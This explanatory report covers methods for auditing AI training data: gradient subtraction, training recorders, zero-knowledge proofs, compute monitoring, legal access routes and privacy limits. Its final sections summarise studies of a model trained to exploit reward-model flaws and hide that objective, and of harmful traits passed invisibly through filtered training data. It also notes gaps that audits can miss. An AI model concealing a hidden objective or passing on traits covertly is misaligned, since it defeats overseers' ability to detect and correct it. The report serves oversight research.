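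Shrikanth and colleagues recovered no sentences when the server used an Adam-type update, though they note that a method designed for that optimiser might succeed. They also recovered none when they added random noise to the gradient, at any level they tried. Unless an auditor's re-run matches the original bit for bit, the remainder will contain reproduction error, which might have a similar effect.

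The method also accepts some wrong sentences. Every sentence it accepted in the film-review test was correct, but with emails of up to 96 tokens, a third of the accepted sentences were wrong. On GPT-2, which needs a reduced version of the method, 38 of the 57 accepted sentences were exact.

Subtraction should work best when the developer has hidden very little. Suppose a GPT-2 batch contains one undeclared document of 500 tokens. The auditor can compute the gradient of the other 491,020 tokens and subtract it from the batch gradient. The remainder comes from only 500 tokens, fewer than the hidden dimension, so the span test could in principle recover the document.

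This would require the weights from just before and just after that step, plus the optimiser's running averages if the developer used AdamW. The arithmetic would also have to be very precise, because the document contributes only about 0.1 percent of the tokens in the average. 32-bit numbers keep about seven significant digits, which may be enough, but bfloat16 keeps only two or three, so rounding could erase the document's contribution. Software that makes training exactly repeatable, like Gensyn's, would help the auditor find the right step, since the first mismatch in a rerun would mark it. All of this is reasoning from how gradients add up, and nobody appears to have tried it on a pretraining run.

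### Working out what kind of data it was

An auditor may be able to classify 25 million hidden tokens, even though that is too many to read. If the hidden data is all computer code, for example, its gradients share a common component. When the gradients are summed, this component grows in proportion to the number of tokens, N, while the part that varies randomly grows only with √N. For 25 million independent tokens, summing would strengthen the common component about 5,000-fold relative to the random part. The real gain would be smaller because neighbouring tokens aren't independent.

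An auditor could compute the average gradient for several kinds of text, such as code, medical papers and novels, and see whose direction best explains the remainder. SELECT already compares texts with a change in weights in a similar way, and Li and Li choose the candidate texts that best explain a mixed gradient. The auditor could also repeat the whole segment several times, adding some of a different kind of text each time, and see which addition shrinks the remainder most. This would be slower but more reliable.

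This too is untested, although Choi and colleagues' altered segments, one of which contained extra code from GitHub, would be a good test. Results would probably be clearest when the hidden data differs a lot from the declared data, but extra web pages in a dataset of web pages might leave a remainder that looks like slightly longer training on the same material. The auditor must also guess which kinds of text to try, but trying a few dozen is much easier than testing millions of documents.

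### Recording every update

An auditor with a trustworthy record of every change to the weights wouldn't have to interpret a remainder. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma add a recorder to the training software. For each update, it stores a hash of the batch and fingerprints of the optimiser's state and of the weights before and after. Each update has to start from the weights the previous one produced, so an unrecorded step would leave two fingerprints that should match but don't.

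A developer could still record one batch and train on another. To catch this, the recorder repeats a random 1 percent of updates and checks that each recorded batch produces the recorded weights. It chooses which updates to repeat only after it has stored their results.

The recorder also hashes every passage of a fixed length in each batch. An auditor can hash a suspect passage in the same way and look for a match. A match shows that the developer used the passage. If the record is sound, the lack of a match shows that the run didn't include the passage in those exact words. An ordinary membership test can't provide evidence that a passage was absent. The system can also show that a run used undeclared data without revealing what the data was.

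Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. The recorder slowed training somewhat. On the largest model, which they trained on two graphics cards, it raised memory use by at most 11 percent. When they spread undeclared text evenly through training in amounts that earlier researchers had found sufficient to plant harmful behaviour, the checks caught it almost every time.

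The random checks can still miss small changes. They would miss a developer who altered 300 updates about 5 percent of the time, and one who altered a single update 99 percent of the time.

The recorder runs on the developer's machines, so the auditor has to trust that the developer can't tamper with it. Liu and Sharma disguise its code to make tampering difficult, and they describe the security of this disguise as an engineering assumption. The record also begins with the starting weights, so if those came from an earlier model, it gives no information about the data that model was trained on.

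### Proving every step

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers involved. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a proof of training as a proof that a developer trained a model correctly on a *committed* dataset, such as one whose hash it has already published.

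If such a proof covers every step from the starting weights to the final ones, no other data can have changed the weights. The auditor still has to find out what the committed dataset contains, because the proof doesn't reveal this. And if another model generated some of the training text, the proof won't cover the data used to train that model.

Most work on language models so far covers LoRA fine-tuning. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes proofs for single LoRA training steps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines the proofs of all the steps into one certificate, which links the finished model to public starting weights and a committed dataset. An auditor can check the certificate in less than a fifth of a second. The system can also prove that the developer kept to limits on how much data came from each source, although the proof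 relies on the source labels being correct.

Training a whole network is much harder to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system, Kaizen, that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, a fairly small image classifier. *zkLLMPoT* avoids this computation by not proving the training. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on that text.

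| System | What it proves | What the researchers tested | Time to make a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akgül and colleagues | A LoRA step on committed data | 2,048 tokens, LoRA ranks of 8 and 16 | 17–31 seconds |
| *VeriLoRA* | A LoRA step | Language models with 3 to 13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds |
| Kaizen | A full training step | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes |
| Liang and colleagues | The loss on the auditor's text | Language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41–59 seconds |

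A fine-tuning run of 200 steps would take about 7 hours to prove at VeriLoRA's fastest speed and 1 to 2 hours at Akgül and colleagues' speed. VeriLoRA's figure excludes the time to make the cryptographic commitments, which the paper describes as the largest part of the total. Even so, a client who pays for a small fine-tuning job could reasonably ask for such a proof. At Kaizen's speed, the 80,957 steps of Gensyn's run would take more than two years to prove, and each of those steps involves far more computation than a training step for VGG-11.

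The times Liang and colleagues report cover the main operations in the model. Their method would let an auditor run a simple membership test without seeing the weights, by measuring the loss on a suspect passage. But it can't show that a declaration is complete, because the proof doesn't establish which data produced the weights.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to extend proofs to the pretraining of the largest models. According to the paper, existing systems convert a model's numbers into a simpler format before proving anything, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the graphics cards did. The proposed design would check the original arithmetic.

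The developer would commit to its data, starting weights and model design before training, then publish hashes of intermediate results at every step. When an auditor picks a step, the developer repeats it and proves that a random sample of its calculations matches the published hashes. Because the proof covers only a sample, it takes much less computation than redoing the whole step.

The developer's hashes aren't enough on their own, because they could describe a run that never took place. The design also includes devices on the cables between machines. These devices make their own hashes of the traffic, and the developer's account has to match those too. The auditor has to trust the devices, and they can't monitor traffic between cards inside the same machine.

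Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, not counting the proofs themselves. Most of that increase comes from making the graphics cards give exactly repeatable results. Keeping the weights from the latest 100 steps would take 81 terabytes of storage. They haven't built the system, and expect a working demonstration to take about three years. They list 13 problems that researchers would have to solve. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres.

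### Counting computation and watching the cables

A perfect record of one training run can't rule out another run that the developer kept secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which considers rules for projects that use thousands of chips for months, therefore separates two tasks. Inspectors have to check that the declared work was what the developer claimed, and that the developer did no other large-scale work.

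*Compute accounting* addresses the second task. Inspectors use sensors such as power meters to estimate how much computing a data centre did. They also rerun samples of the declared work on a separate, physically secured cluster to confirm how much computing it needs, then compare the two totals. If the declared work accounts for only 90 percent of the estimate, the developer has to explain the rest.

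This could expose a large hidden training run, but it would be little help in finding a few hidden documents. Adding 5 percent more data to one of the 18 segments of Choi and colleagues' run would increase the total computing by less than 0.3 percent. A novel of 130,000 tokens would add less than a second to Gensyn's run, which lasted about 26 days at its typical speed. If the developer replaces declared text with the same amount of undeclared text, the total doesn't change.

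*Network taps*, which copy or hash the data passing between chips, would give much more detail. Inspectors could then look for anything the declared work doesn't explain. In the 2026 working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues that totals are too coarse and that taps should capture enough data to identify every pass through a model.

In Cankaya's design, the developer keeps the data and gives the inspectors only hashes. The inspectors later pick random samples, and the developer must supply the matching data to a computer with no outside connections. That computer repeats the work and releases only the results both sides agreed on beforehand. The inspectors never see the training text, but undeclared text in a sampled batch could still cause a mismatch or fail an agreed check.

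The system relies on guards and cameras to make sure that nobody bypasses a tap or adds an unmonitored cable, and both sides inspect the equipment. Cankaya's target is for the added hardware to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists unsolved basic problems, including how to confirm from intercepted traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work, and how to predict the power a given job should use.

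Some developers may not want inspectors to examine their ordinary work. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes protocols that would show that a data centre isn't training a frontier model, without revealing what it is doing. The protocols test for a property that, according to the paper, is present when finished models are run but can't be present in frontier training. They would be enough to enforce a ban on large training runs at a known site, but they wouldn't detect a smaller fine-tuning run on undeclared data.

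None of these devices can monitor a data centre that inspectors don't know about. For hidden data centres, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes relying on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and staff interviews. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology and could start soon, but their success depends on how many people know about the hidden work and how loyal those people are.

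## What may auditors demand, and how much would the data tell them?

An auditor who wants to check a training run usually needs information or access from the developer. As of December 2026, outsiders in Europe and the United States have four main ways to get it. The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and it lets regulators examine models directly. Six US companies have agreed to hire outside auditors. US courts can order a developer to show its data to the people suing it.

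| Type of access | Training data | Final weights | Checkpoints | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Broad description | No | No | No |
| EU evaluation of a model | Not named | Yes, on request | Not named | Not named |
| Auditors hired by US companies | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| Inspection in a US lawsuit | Yes | If the court agrees | If the court agrees | Only if the developer kept them |

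### What EU regulators can see

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of what they trained on, even if the models are open-source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary lists all large public datasets and should help copyright holders judge what types of content a developer used.

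The summary is much too coarse for the tests that Choi and colleagues propose, which need the exact text and its order. Under the template, a developer that collected web pages itself lists the internet domains that supplied the most content, but not the individual pages. It reports the amount of text only in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Gensyn's run, with 400 billion tokens, and the 7B Olmo run, with nearly 6 trillion, would both fall in that band.

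Regulators can ask for more in private. Article 91 of the act lets the Commission request a developer's technical documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

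If the answers are insufficient, or if the office wants to investigate a serious risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the access the Commission may request, including source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. The Commission can request as much access as the developer gives its own employees. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer can't see what the evaluators tested.

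An evaluator with the weights and the code could compute the gradient for a novel suspected of being in the training data and run a membership test. To rerun part of the training, the evaluator would also need the data, its order, the checkpoints and the optimiser's running averages, and the regulation doesn't mention any of these.

The Commission might still be able to get them. Its list of possible forms of access is open-ended, and some of a developer's employees can presumably open the training data. But the power covers access to "the general-purpose AI model", and a developer could argue that the data is separate. A request under Article 91 looks more promising, because regulators may need to see the data to check that a public summary of it is true. Neither article requires developers to save checkpoints or gradients during training, so these may no longer exist when evaluators ask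 for them.

### Auditors hired by the companies

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a safety accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that oversees the whole system.

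In December the companies, with SpaceX now listed in xAI's place, agreed to hire the auditors by the 31st. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have until 31 January to put minimum standards for their controls in place, so some auditors may start before there are any standards to check.

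The auditors' job is to assess the controls, which doesn't necessarily involve the training data. The controls do cover a model's capabilities and alignment during training, so an auditor would have grounds to ask about the training run. But the commitments are voluntary, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce them. The company and the auditor will have to agree on access between themselves.

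A contract can also give an auditor more than the law does. A company could agree to save extra checkpoints, to use software that makes training exactly repeatable, or to install a recorder like the one Liu and Sharma built. These measures have to be in place before training starts, because a contract signed afterwards can give access only to what the company kept.

Having the company pay the auditor is a weakness. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contract the expert has had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. An auditor whom a company hires under the accord would have such a contract.

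### Inspecting data in a lawsuit

In a US civil case, each side can request relevant material from the other, as long as the burden is proportionate to what is at stake. The federal rules let a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic records. Authors who sued OpenAI used this process in 2024 to get access to its training data. Under the agreed terms, their representatives could examine the data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. They could take limited notes but couldn't copy the data.

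In a separate case, OpenAI gave lawyers for *The New York Times* and other newspapers two virtual machines for searching its training data. In November 2024 the lawyers told the court that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, and that OpenAI engineers had then erased the search results on one of the machines. The lawyers had no reason to think this was deliberate, but they and their experts had to redo much of the work. An auditor who works on the developer's computers risks losing work in the same way.

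Finding a novel in the training files is much stronger evidence than a membership test, although the plaintiff still has to connect those files to a particular model. Sometimes that connection isn't needed. In a lawsuit that authors brought against Anthropic, the judge found in June 2025 that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. He ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The central evidence showed how the company had obtained the books, which no analysis of the weights could have revealed.

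A court could also order access to weights or checkpoints if a plaintiff showed that they mattered to the case. A developer generally has to hand over only existing records, so a plaintiff can't expect to get gradients that the developer discarded during training. The plaintiff also depends on the developer to identify all the relevant datasets. But unlike technical tests for undeclared data, a lawsuit lets lawyers question employees under oath and lets a judge punish a company for hiding evidence.

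### The Swedish hospital project

Anything that lets an auditor recover training data could also let a stranger recover it. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, considered this problem in a 2022 case. Two healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, wanted to use federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

IMY concluded in March 2023 that the two would still be disclosing personal data to each other. Either could learn about the other's patients through membership inference or through *model inversion*, which reconstructs data from a trained model. IMY described this as possible, "albeit cumbersome", and warned that its conclusion might not apply to other forms of federated learning. It also noted that patient data is generally secret under Swedish law, but didn't assess whether any exception would allow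 the disclosure.

The finding was a legal assessment of what could happen. The pilot used no real personal data, according to IMY's *Decentraliserad AI inom hälso- och sjukvården* (2023). Even so, *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* reports that the finding kept the project from being extended. It adds that Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that participants assess the risks properly. In their own experiments, Valadi and colleagues found that modern image networks mostly resist reconstruction, but they didn't test tables of patient data, which the hospitals' model used.

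Having only two participants made the problem worse. In the earlier example of secure aggregation, two taxi companies hid their gradients from the server, which saw only the total, (−22, −4). But if the first company also sees the total, it can subtract its own gradient:

(−22, −4) − (−24, −8) = (2, 4)

The result is the other company's gradient. With many participants, the same subtraction would leave a blend of everyone else's data.

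*Can the use of privacy enhancing technologies enable federated learning*, a response to IMY's report, tested differential privacy and *fully homomorphic encryption* as protections on simple models. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, gave promising results. With it, a server could combine the hospitals' updates without being able to read them. But if both hospitals can decrypt the combined model, each could still try to subtract its own contribution.

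### Can a developer protect privacy and still be audited?

European regulators give developers a strong reason to close these leaks. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, set out when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. For a model to qualify, the chance of extracting someone's data from it, or of obtaining that data through prompts, must be insignificant. Meeting this standard frees a developer from many legal duties, but it also removes some of the evidence that a membership test relies on.

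An auditor has to recover much more data than an attacker does, so privacy rules can also stop a project over a leak that is far too small to be useful in an audit. The leak that worried IMY, for example, would have been difficult to exploit.

Privacy protections are a much smaller obstacle if the auditor gets the data directly. Differential privacy, for example, adds noise to each gradient, and that noise can come from a random-number generator that starts from a secret seed. A developer could give the auditor the seed along with the data, so the auditor could recreate the noise and repeat the training step.

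Suppose the taxi developer adds the noise (3, −4) to the average gradient of its two rides, (−11, −2). The noisy gradient is (−8, −6), which moves the weights from (1, 2) to (1.08, 2.06). An outsider who sees both sets of weights can work out only the noisy gradient. An auditor with the two rides and the seed can recompute the noise and check that the declared data gives exactly these weights. (A real system would also limit the length of each ride's gradient, which the auditor could repeat too.)

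The seed would have to stay as secret as the data, because anyone who had it could remove the noise. The auditor would also see personal data, so the developer would need a legal basis for sharing it. Running the check on a secured computer that releases only the result, as Cankaya proposes, would reduce that exposure. None of this helps if the developer refuses the auditor access, which is when the auditor most needs the information that gradients leak.

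### Searching for a hidden objective

The training data may be enough to settle a copyright dispute, but an auditor worried about a model's behaviour also has to work out what the model learned from the data. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, tested how well people can do this.

Researchers secretly trained a language model to exploit the flaws of *reward models*, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents that described 52 such flaws. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit many of the flaws and to hide its objective when asked. The model put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, and also exploited some flaws that the documents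 described but the further training hadn't taught it to exploit.

Four teams then had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. They didn't know the objective or how the researchers had trained the model. Three of the teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it didn't find the objective. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, testing the model's behaviour, and examining its internal activations with *sparse autoencoders*, tools that split activations into parts that people can often interpret.

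This is good evidence that deeper access helps, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the data. The three successful teams had both the data and the weights, and no team had just one of them. An EU evaluator might have only the weights and a plaintiff's expert only the data, so the experiment doesn't show how well either would do.

The data was also unusually revealing because it contained documents that described the flaws in plain English. A real model might pick up a bad objective from thousands of ordinary examples, none of which mentions it. But the researchers had also trained the model to conceal its objective, which made it harder to find by asking questions.

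Later in the study, the researchers, who by then knew the answer, got some of this information through prompts. They had trained the model not to reveal its objective when it wrote as the assistant, but it revealed information about the flaws when they made it write the user's side of a conversation. The fourth team's failure therefore doesn't mean that prompts could never have exposed the objective.

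### When harmless-looking data changes a model

Even an auditor who reads every training example can miss what the examples teach. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the outputs that contained nothing but numbers in the right format. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of these examples. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before the fine-tuning and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

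The model that produces the data is called the *teacher*, and the model that trains on it is the *student*. In a more worrying test, the teacher had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. The researchers again kept only number lists, and they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to almost 10 percent of a set of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1 percent for students of normal teachers. When the researchers asked language models to examine the data, the models could not reliably detect the hidden trait.

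The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers carry no hidden message that any model could read. The taxi model shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher starts with the weights (1, 2) and trains on the 3-kilometre ride that cost €9, which moves its weights to (1.24, 2.08). It then estimates €5.40 for a ride of 1 kilometre with two bags. A student that also starts at (1, 2) trains on that estimate:

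- The student's own estimate is €5, which is €0.40 too low, so its gradient is (−0.8, −1.6).
- With a learning rate of 0.01, its weights become (1.008, 2.016).
- Its estimate for the 3-kilometre ride rises from €5 to €5.04, which is closer to €9.

The student's estimate has moved towards the right price for a ride it was never trained on. An auditor could not learn about the €9 ride from a short ride with two bags for €5.40. But a student that started at (2, 2) would estimate more than €5.40 for the short ride, so training would reduce its weights. Its estimate for the 3-kilometre ride would fall from €8 to €7.94, further from the real price.

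Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this for a teacher and student that start from the same weights and each take one very small step. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that shows how much each of the model's outputs changes when each weight changes. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move in the direction

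JᵀJΔ

The dot product of this direction with Δ is ‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative, so the student can't move away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. The proof doesn't cover long training runs, in which the student's path could be very different, but the experiments show that the effect can persist over thousands of examples.

Re-execution wouldn't detect this effect. The developer could declare every number list honestly, and the auditor could repeat the training and get exactly the same weights, without either of them knowing that the data had made the model prefer owls. Testing the finished model would be more useful here than reading the data, because a question about favourite animals reveals the change. But the auditor would have to think of that question, and a model trained to conceal a trait might give a false answer.

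Knowing which model wrote the data would also help. The EU's template for public summaries asks developers about the models they used to produce AI-generated data. If one of those models shares a base with the new model, an auditor would know that a trait could have passed between them, and could ask to test that teacher as well. The model's name alone wouldn't be enough, because the owl-loving teacher was an ordinary model with an extra instruction.
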